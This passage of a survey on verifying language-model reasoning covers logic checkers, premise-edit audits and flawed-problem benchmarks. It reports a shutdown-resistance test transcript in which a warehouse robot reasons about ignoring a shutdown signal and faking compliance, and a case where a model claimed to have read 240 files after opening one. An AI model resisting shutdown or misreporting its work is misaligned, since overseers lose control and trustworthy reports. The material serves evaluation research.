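Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately corrupted traces. In one experiment, they paired each problem with a trace from a different problem. The model answered 81.7% of problems within the training range correctly without ever writing a valid trace. Given a problem about a shark's bones, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth that ended in 0, then gave the correct answer, 11.

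The swapped traces apparently contributed nothing to the model's 81.7% score, since a model trained to give only an answer scored 87.6%. The model with swapped traces still scored high because most problems in the training range are short. It solved nearly all of those with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15. Beyond the training range, it did about as well as a model that always answers 0.

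In another experiment, the traces were unreadable but useful. Puduppully and colleagues replaced the opening sentences of each training trace with the same words and symbols in random order and left the rest intact. The models learned to write a jumble followed by normal sentences, and none of their traces passed the checker. This is how often they answered correctly:

| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
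|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| No trace | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

With 30% of sentences shuffled, the model still did far better than one with no trace. In one correct solution, the first readable step used the correct value 13, which appeared only in the jumbled text before that step and not in the problem. A trace can evidently help a model compute an answer without being a valid argument for it, though this doesn't show how the model uses the text.

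A third set of experiments concerned unnecessary steps. Ye and colleagues had observed that models trained on iGSM compute only what the question needs, and took this as evidence of planning. But the training traces also computed only what was needed. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of its traces for 15-operation problems contained no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

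They also gave the original model familiar-looking problems with a new question. In training, the question had always been about the last quantity in the chain, such as the organs in a salt marsh. When the question was about salivary glands instead, the model tended to compute the organs anyway, although it almost never computed the walruses. Among correctly answered 20-operation problems, changing the question raised the share of traces with unnecessary quantities from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger problems with more irrelevant premises, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most traces still contained nothing unnecessary, so the result weakens the argument for planning but doesn't refute it. The checker passes traces with unnecessary steps because those steps can still be valid.

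### Translating English into logic

Few real traces come in a fixed format. To check the others, researchers have a language model translate them into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for properties, for "and", "or", "not" and "if", and for "every" and "some". The premises about Pip become:

- ∀x (Wren(x) → Bird(x)): for every x, if x is a wren, x is a bird.
- ∀x (Bird(x) → Feathers(x))
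- Wren(pip)
- Cork(pip)

A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, can then test whether "Pip has feathers" follows from the premises. It adds the opposite, ¬Feathers(pip), to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird and therefore has feathers. This contradicts the added line, so the conclusion follows. If the prover instead finds a contradiction after adding "Pip has feathers" itself, the premises refute that statement. If neither addition produces a contradiction, the premises neither prove nor refute it.

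The proof is exact, but it applies to the translation rather than the original text. Suppose the translator uses Wren(x) in the premise "All wrens are birds" but writes "Pip is a wren" as IsAWren(pip). The prover treats Wren and IsAWren as unrelated symbols, so it cannot derive Bird(pip), and the checker rejects a valid step.

A mistranslation can also let an invalid step through. Without the premise that Pip is a wren, nothing in the query supports the step "Pip lives in Cork, so Pip has feathers". But if the translator writes "Every bird has feathers" as ∀x (Bird(x) ∧ Feathers(x)), using "and" instead of "if", the formula means that everything is a bird and has feathers. The prover then correctly derives Feathers(pip), and the step passes.

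Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the Zheng of ProcessBench) presents MATP, a system that uses GPT-4o as the translator and Vampire as the prover. In one problem about football referees, GPT-4o used different symbols for the same phrase, "referee observer". In another, it translated a list joined by "or" as if it were joined by "and", which made the statement stronger. In a third, the trace included the statement "A pet dog is a type of pet", which is true by definition. GPT-4o translated this as the claim that every dog is a pet, and MATP marked the step as unsupported.

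### What MATP checks

MATP labels each step true, false or unknown, depending on whether the original premises prove it, refute it or do neither. It then checks whether the true steps alone settle the question. It uses both results, together with the answer, to sort each trace into one of six categories.

| Category | Answer | Steps | Do the true steps settle the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Right | All true | Yes |
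| T2 | Right | Some false or unknown | Yes |
| T3 | Right | All true | No |
| T4 | Right | Some false or unknown | No |
| F1 | Wrong | All true | Not used |
| F2 | Wrong | Some false or unknown | Not used |

In one of the odd cases T3 picks out, GPT-3.5 was asked whether Fiona was not big. It proved that Anne was big and then gave the right answer about Fiona.

MATP tests each step against all the premises, not just the ones the trace cites. The translator might split the Cork trace into "Pip lives in Cork" and "Pip has feathers". Both statements follow from the four premises in the query, and the second answers the question, so MATP would put the trace in T1, the best category. MATP can therefore show that every statement in a trace follows from the premises, but not that the trace gives good reasons for those statements. A prover could apply the stricter rule, testing each step against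 only the premises it cites, if the translator also recorded which premises each "so" depends on.

Zheng and colleagues ran MATP on 10,830 traces that ten models wrote for 1,083 problems. Two of the three problem sets, ProntoQA-OOD and ProofWriter, consist of simple sentences generated from templates. People wrote the third, FOLIO, in more natural English. To test MATP's step labels, three of the researchers labelled the steps of 600 traces by hand. The scores below are macro F1 out of 100, which measures agreement with the hand labels and gives the three labels equal weight.

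| Problem set | MATP | GPT-4o asked directly | DeepSeek-R1 asked directly | Traces MATP could not process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD | 94.3 | 47.8 | 61.3 | 1.0% |
| ProofWriter | 91.2 | 49.4 | 42.4 | 1.2% |
| FOLIO | 84.4 | 45.2 | 37.6 | 31.9% |

The models that judged steps directly often rejected correct ones when the inference was implicit or took several stages. The gap is large enough to suggest that the prover works better on problems like these, but the exact scores are less certain. Rare labels count as much as common ones, so a few mistakes can change a score a lot. On ProntoQA-OOD, MATP scored 100 on the traces of eight models and 55.4 on those of another. The 600 traces also came only from cases in which the prover could run the translation, which favours MATP.

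MATP also has the advantage of an answer key, which it would lack in ordinary use. If the prover's result for the final conclusion differs from the key, the system discards the translation and tries again, up to three attempts in all. This removes many bad translations, but it can't catch a mistranslated step that leaves the final result unchanged, as happened with the pet dog. Before translating, MATP also discards sentences with expressions such as "possible" or "not necessarily", so it never checks a trace's more tentative claims.

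Zheng and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy on the simpler problems produced traces of different quality. On ProntoQA-OOD, more than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's traces were in T1, whereas general-purpose models such as LLaMA-3.1-8B often gave right answers without a sufficient set of true steps. On FOLIO, every model produced more traces with faulty steps. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to their own tool and partly to problems that depend on unstated background knowledge.

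### Letting the translator add premises

Unstated knowledge is a bigger problem in everyday reasoning, where people rarely say that a city is in a country or that a customer is a person. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) lets the translating model supply such premises. The model writes a short Python program for Z3, another automatic solver, and keeps definitions, common knowledge and the claims in the text separate.

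Their system stops if the claims contradict each other or the common knowledge the model added. It also stops if the model listed the conclusion among its additions, though this never happened in the experiments. A model could still add "Everything that lives in Cork has feathers", which makes the Cork step valid without stating its conclusion.

Pei and colleagues tested the system on three datasets and compared it with the same language model working without a solver. They counted a program that failed to run as a wrong verdict. These are the results with common knowledge allowed:

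| Dataset | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with solver | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 43.5% | 89.5% | 54.5% | 91.0% |
| FOLIO | 72.4% | 70.9% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| REVEAL, MuSiQue questions | 55.0% | 74.2% | 64.2% | 78.3% |
| REVEAL, StrategyQA questions | 79.2% | 59.2% | 75.8% | 68.3% |

REVEAL is the most relevant of these because it consists of language-model traces for ordinary questions, with human labels for whether the reasoning is logically correct. The solver helped on MuSiQue, whose questions are about specific facts, such as who held an office, but hurt on StrategyQA, whose questions are more abstract. One StrategyQA question asks whether something is "longer than every number discovered in Pi", and it's unclear how a translator should express that for the solver.

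Many of the losses on StrategyQA came from programs that didn't run. Only 71.7% of GPT-4o's programs ran, and those gave the right verdict 82.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% without the added common-knowledge premises. These premises didn't help on ProofWriter, where the rules often go against common sense and the additions sometimes contradicted the text. GPT-4o scored 95.5% there without them.

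The solver also revealed mistakes in the datasets. ProofWriter labels some questions "unknown" even though its premises settle them, because the label generator never inferred "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". When Pei and colleagues accepted a true or false verdict on questions labelled "unknown", every program that ran was right. A checker's measured accuracy therefore depends on the labels too.

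### Proofs in a small formal language

A model can avoid the translation problem by writing its argument directly in a formal language. Mathematicians use languages such as Lean for this, but Lean is large, and a model that has seen little of it may fail for reasons unrelated to logic. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) therefore use NDL, a proof language that takes only a few pages to describe, and include the description and some examples in the prompt.

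One task consists of 400 problems in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words like "and" and "if". The problems use letters to stand for statements, with no subject matter. Half the problems give premises and a conclusion to prove, and the others ask for a proof of a single "if" statement. Most are easy for a logician. Three-quarters contain at most three different letters, which allow at most eight combinations of true and false.

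In an NDL proof, each line applies a named rule to statements already proved or temporarily assumed. The checker works through the lines and stops at the first one that breaks a rule. It would reject the Cork step, because no rule leads from that premise to that conclusion.

The checker also rejects much smaller mistakes. In NDL, "p & q & r" means "p & (q & r)", but in one proof Gemini 2.5 Pro treated it as "(p & q) & r" and extracted the wrong half. Its English explanation of its strategy was right, but the proof failed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second, more lenient checker. It repairs missing semicolons and brackets, treats "A and B" as the same as "B and A", ignores double negatives, and tolerates confusion between the left and right halves of a statement, but it still rejects a conclusion that doesn't follow.

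| Model | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

Across 24 models, the lenient checker raised the score by 19 percentage points on average. The gain was largest for mid-performing models. It was small for the best models, which made few minor errors, and for the weakest, whose proofs had more serious errors. For o4-mini, the checker made about 2.5 repairs per proof.

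The strict score is appropriate if the proof will go into a system that accepts only correct NDL. The lenient score better measures the validity of the reasoning, though Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that following a few pages of clear rules is arguably part of reasoning well. The same issue affects the iGSM results, where a trace with one undefined letter counts as invalid.

Not all the failures were slips. In one problem, GPT-5 had to prove A and C, and A was the difficult part. It planned to derive A from "not C or A" but never explained why A would hold if C were false. Models also wrote proof steps that they rejected when asked about the same inference separately. A model's success at judging single steps is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid the same mistakes in a long argument.

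These results concern proofs that models wrote on request. A model may do its actual reasoning in a private English trace and then write the NDL at the end, so checking the proof would not check the trace.

### Whether the answer follows from the trace

A valid trace can be followed by an answer that it doesn't support. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o correctly proved that Bob was white but then answered the question incorrectly. When the trace's conclusion and the answer are both formal, a program can compare them. The shark problem fails this comparison because the trace ends in 0 and the answer is 11.

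Open-ended tasks may have no single right answer, and the response may have no sentence that states the conclusion. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether the answer reflects the direction of the reasoning. This method has the weaknesses of other model graders, and its judgments are not proofs, but it works on existing transcripts from safety evaluations without rerunning the model that produced them.

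The scanner looks for six kinds of inconsistency, in this order, and assigns the first that fits:

- Absent reasoning: the text only repeats the question or makes general remarks.
- Contradictory reasoning: it argues for incompatible conclusions.
- Apparent confusion: it is incoherent without clearly contradicting itself.
- Reasoning reversal: it concludes one thing and the answer says another.
- Reasoning abandonment: it raises specific considerations that the answer ignores.
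- Perfunctory reasoning: it is too thin to have produced so specific an answer.

Considering several options before settling on one does not count as inconsistent. Neither does a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, if the reasoning leads to that letter. Reversal is the only clear case of an answer conflicting with its trace. Absent and perfunctory reasoning are closer to failures of sufficiency, and contradiction and confusion are faults within the trace. A prover would not help with contradictory premises, as in the Anne and Stockholm example.

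To test the scanner, Santano assembled 60 transcripts from an evaluation of whether models seek power or resist shutdown. Fifteen were consistent originals. In 32 others, Santano edited the reasoning or the answer to introduce one of the six faults. Eight had no usable answer, and five were borderline. In one edited transcript, a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal and perhaps fake compliance, but the altered answer says it accepts the command.

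Santano reports that the scanner had an overall precision of 0.96 (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and an overall recall of 0.71 (the share of relevant cases it found). Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same instructions, had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.63. The scanner labelled every consistent transcript correctly, but only half of the confused ones and none of the contradictory ones. In many of these errors it may have detected an inconsistency but chosen the wrong kind, because its precision of 0.94 for the "consistent" label implies that it passed only about one faulty transcript as consistent. The figures are rough because there were so few examples of each kind.

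Santano then ran the scanner on transcripts from three models. The share it marked inconsistent ranged from 0% to 26%. On open-ended moral questions, the share was about 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for gpt-oss-120b. It was generally higher on multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation. In one question, about which stage of development a text came from, Gemini's reasoning first leaned towards pretraining and then concluded that the text pointed to an evaluation, but its answer was "pretraining".

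The highest rate, Gemini's 26%, came mostly from "perfunctory" reasoning. But Gemini provides only a summary of its trace, which can look thin even when the full trace is not. Many of DeepSeek's flagged transcripts had "absent" reasoning, and the example Santano prints has no trace at all. In these cases an evaluator has too little text to rely on, but that is weak evidence that the models' answers conflicted with their reasoning.

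### Exact checking and range of subjects

The most exact checks cover the fewest subjects. The iGSM checker has a record of every quantity and every permitted input, but it can't check a trace about anything else. A theorem prover can check traces on subjects as varied as wrens, pets and football referees if a model translates the sentences correctly, but translation gets harder as the language becomes more natural. MATP failed to process about 1% of traces on the template-based problems and 32% on FOLIO. Santano's scanner can process almost any transcript, but it relies on a model's judgment.

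Better translators should make formal checking work on more kinds of reasoning. The systems described here used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. But even a better translator will have to decide what a vague sentence means, and some steps, like the inference from "It's a cat" to "It has four legs", are not valid under any faithful translation.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with traces that they can't check. If a prover can check 68 of 100 traces and finds 60 of them valid, leaving out the other 32 gives a score of 88%, while counting them as failures gives 60%. Zheng and colleagues leave such traces out of their categories, and Pei and colleagues count a program that doesn't run as an error. Leaving traces out favours a model whose difficult arguments happen to be untranslatable, while counting them as failures penalises a model for writing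 natural English. It is better to report how many traces passed, how many failed and how many the prover could not check.

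## Whether conclusions change when premises change

A prover can show that a conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the model would have reached a different conclusion from different premises. To find that out, a tester changes a premise and runs the model again. A conclusion is premise-sensitive if it changes when a premise it depends on changes and stays the same when an unrelated premise changes, so the tester has to check both cases.

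### The test on Pip

If a tester deletes "Every bird has feathers" from the Pip problem, a model can still answer "yes", because it has learned elsewhere that wrens have feathers. An invented word removes this shortcut, as when the premise is "Every bird has plims" and the question is whether Pip has plims.

| Edit to the problem | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | Pip has plims |
| "Every bird has plims" becomes "No bird has plims" | Pip has no plims |
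| Delete "Every bird has plims" | The premises don't settle it |
| Delete "Pip is a wren" | The premises don't settle it |
| "Cork" becomes "Galway" | Pip has plims |
| Delete "Pip lives in Cork" | Pip has plims |

Each run produces a new trace, so this test doesn't judge a single trace as a prover does. It shows how the model's conclusions vary with the problem, and a model could pass with steps that don't follow. (Testers can also edit the trace and leave the problem alone, which tests whether the model uses what it has written.)

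*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) measures the two kinds of failure separately by editing the premises of problems that the model at first answers correctly. Inertia is how often the model keeps its answer when the edit should change it, and over-flip is how often it changes its answer when the edit should make no difference. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had an inertia of 60% and an over-flip of 0%. It always revised its answer correctly when Dhanda added a premise that supported the conclusion, but never when Dhanda removed support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion.

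An even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" to every edited problem. It got the problems with deleted support right only because "uncertain" happened to be the correct answer. Dhanda tested each model on just 20 or 30 problems, and the models chose a label without writing a trace. The results show why both measures are needed, but they are weak evidence about current models.

Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, compared deleting a redundant rule with deleting an essential one. Three small models got every problem right when a redundant rule was missing, but only 25% to 29.5% when an essential rule was missing. If the test had deleted only redundant rules, these models would have appeared perfectly robust.

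### Interventional grounding audits

An answer can respond correctly to an edit even if some steps in the trace do not. Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, therefore tests each step. The problems come from ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles about invented categories, with premises such as "Bunpuses are belnuses" and "Rex is a bunpus". Each puzzle has a proof tree, a record of the premises and earlier steps that each step directly needs. The audit works like this:

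1. The model solves the original puzzle. A program reduces the conclusion of each step to a standard form, such as is(rex, belnus), so that differences in wording don't count.
2. The tester picks a premise, replaces its main category word with a new word throughout the puzzle, and runs the model again. The new word is the old one with "zq" in front.
3. As a control, the tester rewords the premise without changing its meaning, for instance from "All X are Y" to "Every X is a Y", and runs the model once more.
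4. The program matches the model's steps to those in the proof tree by their conclusions. Matching by step number would go wrong whenever a model restated a premise as a step of its own.
5. The program compares each step's conclusion across the three runs. If the new word changed it and the rewording did not, the verdict is "grounded". If neither changed it, the verdict is "insensitive".

A third verdict covers steps that changed under both edits, a fourth covers steps that changed only under the rewording, and a fifth covers text the program could not parse. The tester repeats the procedure for every premise and compares the verdicts with the proof tree.

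In the Pip problem, changing "plims" to "zqplims" changes the last conclusion to "Pip has zqplims", so that step is grounded in the premise about birds. Changing "Cork" to "zqCork" does not change the conclusion, so the step is insensitive to the premise that mentions Cork, as it should be.

Nakamura ran the audit on 50 puzzles, all of which GPT-4o answered correctly. The audit found 150 of the 183 dependencies it could check and reported 39 that the proof trees did not contain. Its precision was therefore 0.794, its recall 0.820, and its F1 score 0.806.

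The main baseline, self-consistency, scored 0.343. It runs the same puzzle five times and treats a step that stays the same as dependent on every premise. It is easy to beat because it never changes a premise and so cannot identify which ones matter. A simpler method that compares strings of text scored 0.787, within the audit's 95% confidence interval of 0.760 to 0.852. Most of the advantage over self-consistency therefore seems to come from changing premises, and little from putting conclusions into a standard form. The audit's score drops to 0.703 if dependencies that the program could not parse or match count as missed.

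### Why the 66% figure is weaker than it sounds

Nakamura labels a puzzle "right answer, wrong reasoning" if the answer is correct but at least one step is insensitive to a premise that it needs according to the proof tree. This happened in 33 of the 50 puzzles (66%). However, all 33 cases involve premises that introduce an individual, such as "Rex is a bunpus", and the audit is known to be unreliable for such premises, so the figure may overstate how often correct answers came with faulty reasoning.

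The audit has the same flaw on the Pip problem. To test whether "Pip is a bird" depends on "Pip is a wren", it changes "wren" to "zqwren" throughout. The premises are now "Every zqwren is a bird" and "Pip is a zqwren", so a perfect reasoner would still conclude that Pip is a bird, and the audit would mark the step as insensitive.

When Nakamura ran the audit on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the audit detected nearly all the dependencies outside its blind spot, with an F1 of 0.994. Yet it labeled 49 of the 50 puzzles "right answer, wrong reasoning", because the model wrote its steps in such a regular form that the blind spot affected almost every trace. Treating the frequency of this label as an error rate would make the model look worse than GPT-4o because its traces are more regular.

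In an earlier version of the study, the figure for GPT-4o was 28%, or 14 puzzles, two of which involved other kinds of premise. Nakamura then corrected how the program inserted new words and matched steps, and collected all the outputs again. The figure rose to 66%, and every case was within the blind spot. The audit is a promising way to detect dependencies, but it has not shown that GPT-4o reasoned badly on these puzzles.

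Nakamura's remedy is to change the word in only one premise. If "Pip is a wren" becomes "Pip is a zqwren" while "Every wren is a bird" stays the same, "Pip is a bird" no longer follows. But every later step may change too, including steps that do not use the edited premise directly. A filter therefore discounts a change if the previous step also changed. With both kinds of substitution and the filter, recall rose to 0.895 and F1 to 0.819. The filter works only when the proof is a single chain. The broken puzzles also often led to text that the program could not parse.

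### Missing, contradictory and false premises

Some edits make a problem impossible to solve as stated, and the right response is to point that out. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested this with the Premise Critique Bench, a set of 1,200 flawed mathematics problems, and 15 models. They used four kinds of error:

- a new premise contradicts an existing one
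- a statement that looks like an inference from the premises contradicts them
- a partial solution contains a mistake, and the model has to continue it
- a complete solution contains mistakes, and the model gets a new question about something else

When the prompt did not mention possible errors, the models identified between 4.0% (o4-mini) and 40.5% (DeepSeek-V3) of the flaws. Telling them to check raised the range to 53.5%–77.9%, and o4-mini's rate to 74.2%. Direct contradictions were the easiest to detect, and mistakes in a partial solution were the hardest.

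In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which would be 91 yards, but the problem also says she uses 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the contradiction in its trace and returned to it several times, then ignored the fraction and gave an answer that didn't mention the contradiction. A grader who read the trace and one who read only the answer would disagree about whether the model had detected the flaw. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) describes similar behaviour when a needed premise is absent. Reasoning models often identified the missing premise early but did not commit to that judgment, and their responses were two to four times as long as usual.

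None of Li and colleagues' four measures counts objections to sound problems, so the higher rates with a warning could partly reflect models objecting more often whether or not a problem is sound. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows that this can happen. When prompted to challenge premises, a Llama model objected to 74% of false premises but also to 57% of sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions, so it did not distinguish between them.

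*More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) does include this control. It uses 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 variants in which essential information is missing or contradictory, in English, French and Greek. With an ordinary prompt, the two Qwen3 models recognised about a quarter of the unsolvable problems, and most of the other models recognised fewer. All six models recognised far more when the prompt allowed for unsolvable problems. But two of them, versions of Llama adapted to French or Greek, also rejected many more solvable problems in that language.

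Contradictory premises also make it unclear which answer is correct. When Bao and colleagues added a fact that contradicted the rest of a problem, their three small models scored 0%. The answer key labels every question about a contradictory problem "false", and a problem counts as correct only if all its answers match. As in the Stockholm example, "true" would be just as defensible in classical logic, and many people would decline to answer. The models did not follow the answer key's convention, but that does not necessarily mean they reasoned badly.

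GPT-4o gave the required answer, "false", to 56% of the individual questions. Some of its other responses are clearer evidence of bad reasoning. In these, the model had the premises "if A then B", "A" and "not B", noted the conflict, and concluded B anyway.

### Newer models

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems in autumn 2026. The two problems in a pair differ in one value or assumption, which makes one of them physically impossible. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer. The models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them about flaws.

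Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems in their first run, while the older Opus 4.8 rejected 7. The sound versions were an essential control for gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 sound ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

One problem involves a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. Under the given loads, the left end should rise 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that it has moved down 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra replied that the problem could not be solved. Fable 5.1 pointed out that the reading was inconsistent with the rest, solved the problem without it, and marked the original "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had not lifted.

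Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In all 12 replies they stated the flaw, and in 11 they answered a corrected problem, according to AI raters and numerical checks. A scorer should treat the written reasoning in these replies very differently from Sonnet 5's, because it may be valid for the corrected problem. The mistake is in the status, so software that reads only the status would still go wrong.

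Yang and Wang then changed the answer format for four models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. The table gives the results for the old format first, then the new one.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Sound problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
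| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

On the impossible problems alone, the new format seems to help three models a lot and Sonnet 5.5 a little. But the last column shows that Sonnet 5.5 gained nothing overall. That column is the best summary of the three, because a model cannot score well on it by accepting or rejecting everything.

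*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 99 harder cases from research mathematics. Reviewers had rejected these problems because they were contradictory, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. GLM-5, the best of 11 models, identified the flaw 49.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for GPT-5 and 26.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Newer models have improved on a related task. In the BrokenArXiv benchmark (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, in *Beyond Benchmarks*), models have to try to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. When it was introduced in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved them. GPT-6 Astra has since largely solved the March edition. On the harder August edition, it claimed no proof in its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said that it could not prove it in the other 91.

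The 91 responses are harder to interpret, because a model that expressed doubt about everything could also have produced them. A response gets three points for identifying the falsehood and two for admitting failure, so a model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 80.2% and 86.3% on the August, September and October editions, and Gemini 4 Argon scored between 39.8% and 54.2%.

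In a separate experiment on 56 statements from the March edition, Dekoninck and colleagues asked the models to judge whether each statement was true, using both the original true versions and the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right about 81.3% of the true statements and 60.7% of the altered ones. The two other models also did better on the true statements, which suggests a tendency to accept any statement that looks like a theorem.

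### Conclusions with two independent supports

Suppose the Pip problem also contains the premises "Pip wears a ring" and "Everything that wears a ring has plims". If the tester deletes "Every bird has plims", it still follows that Pip has plims, and a model that says so is right. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough to produce it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that burns down because of a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike. Either one alone would have burned it down, although both played a part.

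Repeating the test does not help, since a sound reasoner gives the same answer every time. The tester has to work out beforehand which premises the conclusion needs. Deleting a premise that every possible proof uses should change the conclusion, while deleting one that no proof uses should change nothing. If only some proofs use a premise, like the one about birds here, the tester has to delete at least one premise from each proof at the same time. Without the rules about birds and rings, the remaining premises no longer settle whether Pip has plims.

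A solver can find superfluous premises when the problem is in a formal language. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) uses one to remove premises from reconstructed arguments, but only those that appear in no valid proof. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead asks models to name the information they could do without, then checks whether the rest still supports the answer.

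Deleting a premise is safer than negating it here. "No bird has plims" would contradict the premises about the ring, and the problem would then test how the model handles contradictions.

Checking the trace can also reveal a failure that checking only the conclusion would miss. After the tester deletes the rule about birds, a sound trace should use the ring to reach the conclusion. If the trace still reads "Pip is a bird, so Pip has plims", the conclusion is right, but the premises no longer support that step.

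### Conclusions the model already knows

Suppose a model is told that all birds have feathers and that wrens are birds, then asked whether wrens have feathers. If it still answers "yes" after the rule about birds is removed, it may be using information about wrens from its training. This is less likely if the rule is about an invented feature, such as "plims". The answer about feathers is reasonable, but it does not follow from the remaining premises, so the prompt should make clear whether the model may use outside knowledge. It is also useful to ask the question without the critical premise before running the main test. If the model already gives the expected answer, that question cannot be used to show that its conclusion depends on the premise.

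Invented words largely solve this problem in logic puzzles, but they help little in medicine or history, where replacing the terms would remove the knowledge the reasoning depends on. They also don't stop a model from recognising a familiar type of problem.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested models on riddles that call for a trick and on altered versions with no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the original riddles correctly but only 30.1% of the altered ones. In 77.8% of its attempts at the altered riddles, it still reasoned as if there were a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 3.4% of its attempts, so not all recent models fail this way. The traces are useful evidence of why Claude's answers were wrong, because they show it applying the old solution to a new problem.

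### Variation between runs

A conclusion can also change by chance, because the same model can write different traces for the same problem. This variation caused 36 of the 39 false dependencies in Nakamura's audit of GPT-4o, even though the temperature was set to zero, which is supposed to make outputs as repeatable as possible. The other three arose when a change in one step carried over to later steps.

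Nakamura suggests running each edited problem three times and taking the majority result. If a step's conclusion changes by chance in 10% of runs, a single run after an irrelevant edit gives a false result 10% of the time. With three independent runs, the majority result is false with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The tester should also rerun the unedited problem to estimate how often the conclusion changes by chance. Repetition doesn't correct errors that recur in every run, such as the blind spot for "Pip is a wren".

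A few runs close together do not always show how much a model's results vary. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of Yang and Wang's 30 impossible problems in its first three runs. In a new collection that began about a day later with the same prompts, it rejected 12. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the company had changed the model or the model's results varied more than the first three runs had shown. If testers alternate between the original and edited problems, a change in the model is likely to affect both about equally, so testers are less likely to mistake it for an effect of the edit.

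## Whether a trace exposes its claims to refutation

Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. A reasoning trace contains claims, the checks the model made, and the reasons it gave. Falsifiability can therefore mean something different for each of these, and each needs its own failure test.

| Property | What the tester does | What counts as failure | Control |
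|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rule something out | Tries to describe a finding that would contradict each claim | No such finding is possible | A definite claim that happens to be true should pass |
| The model seeks contrary evidence and responds to it | Records each check and what the model concludes afterwards | The checks could not have exposed an error, or the model keeps a claim that the results contradict | A model whose claim is right should keep it |
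| Stated reasons predict other answers | Uses the reasons to predict the model's answer to a related question, then asks it | The prediction is wrong | Someone who has not seen the reasons makes the same prediction |

### Claims that rule something out

"Pip has feathers" passes the first test because a featherless Pip would refute it. "Pip has feathers, unless Pip is an unusual bird" fails if the trace contains no definition of "unusual", because then nothing about Pip's appearance could refute it.

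False claims can easily be open to refutation. In one case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had to review 240 proofs and reported that it had read every file in full, but the log showed that it had opened only one. The report was specific enough to be refuted by the log, whereas "I reviewed the proofs carefully" would have been much harder to check.

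A grader who rewarded only refutability would prefer a confident false claim to one honestly qualified with "probably". No single case can refute "Pip probably has feathers", so tentative claims are better judged over many cases. If a model says "probably" a hundred times and is right in only twenty, it is misusing the word.

Other claims look specific but would have been the same whatever the data showed. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) gave two agents (models that can run tools) the same American health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. So the claim that a defensible analysis shows a link rules out very little. It would be more open to refutation if the agent had fixed its method before seeing any results.

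### Wason's number task

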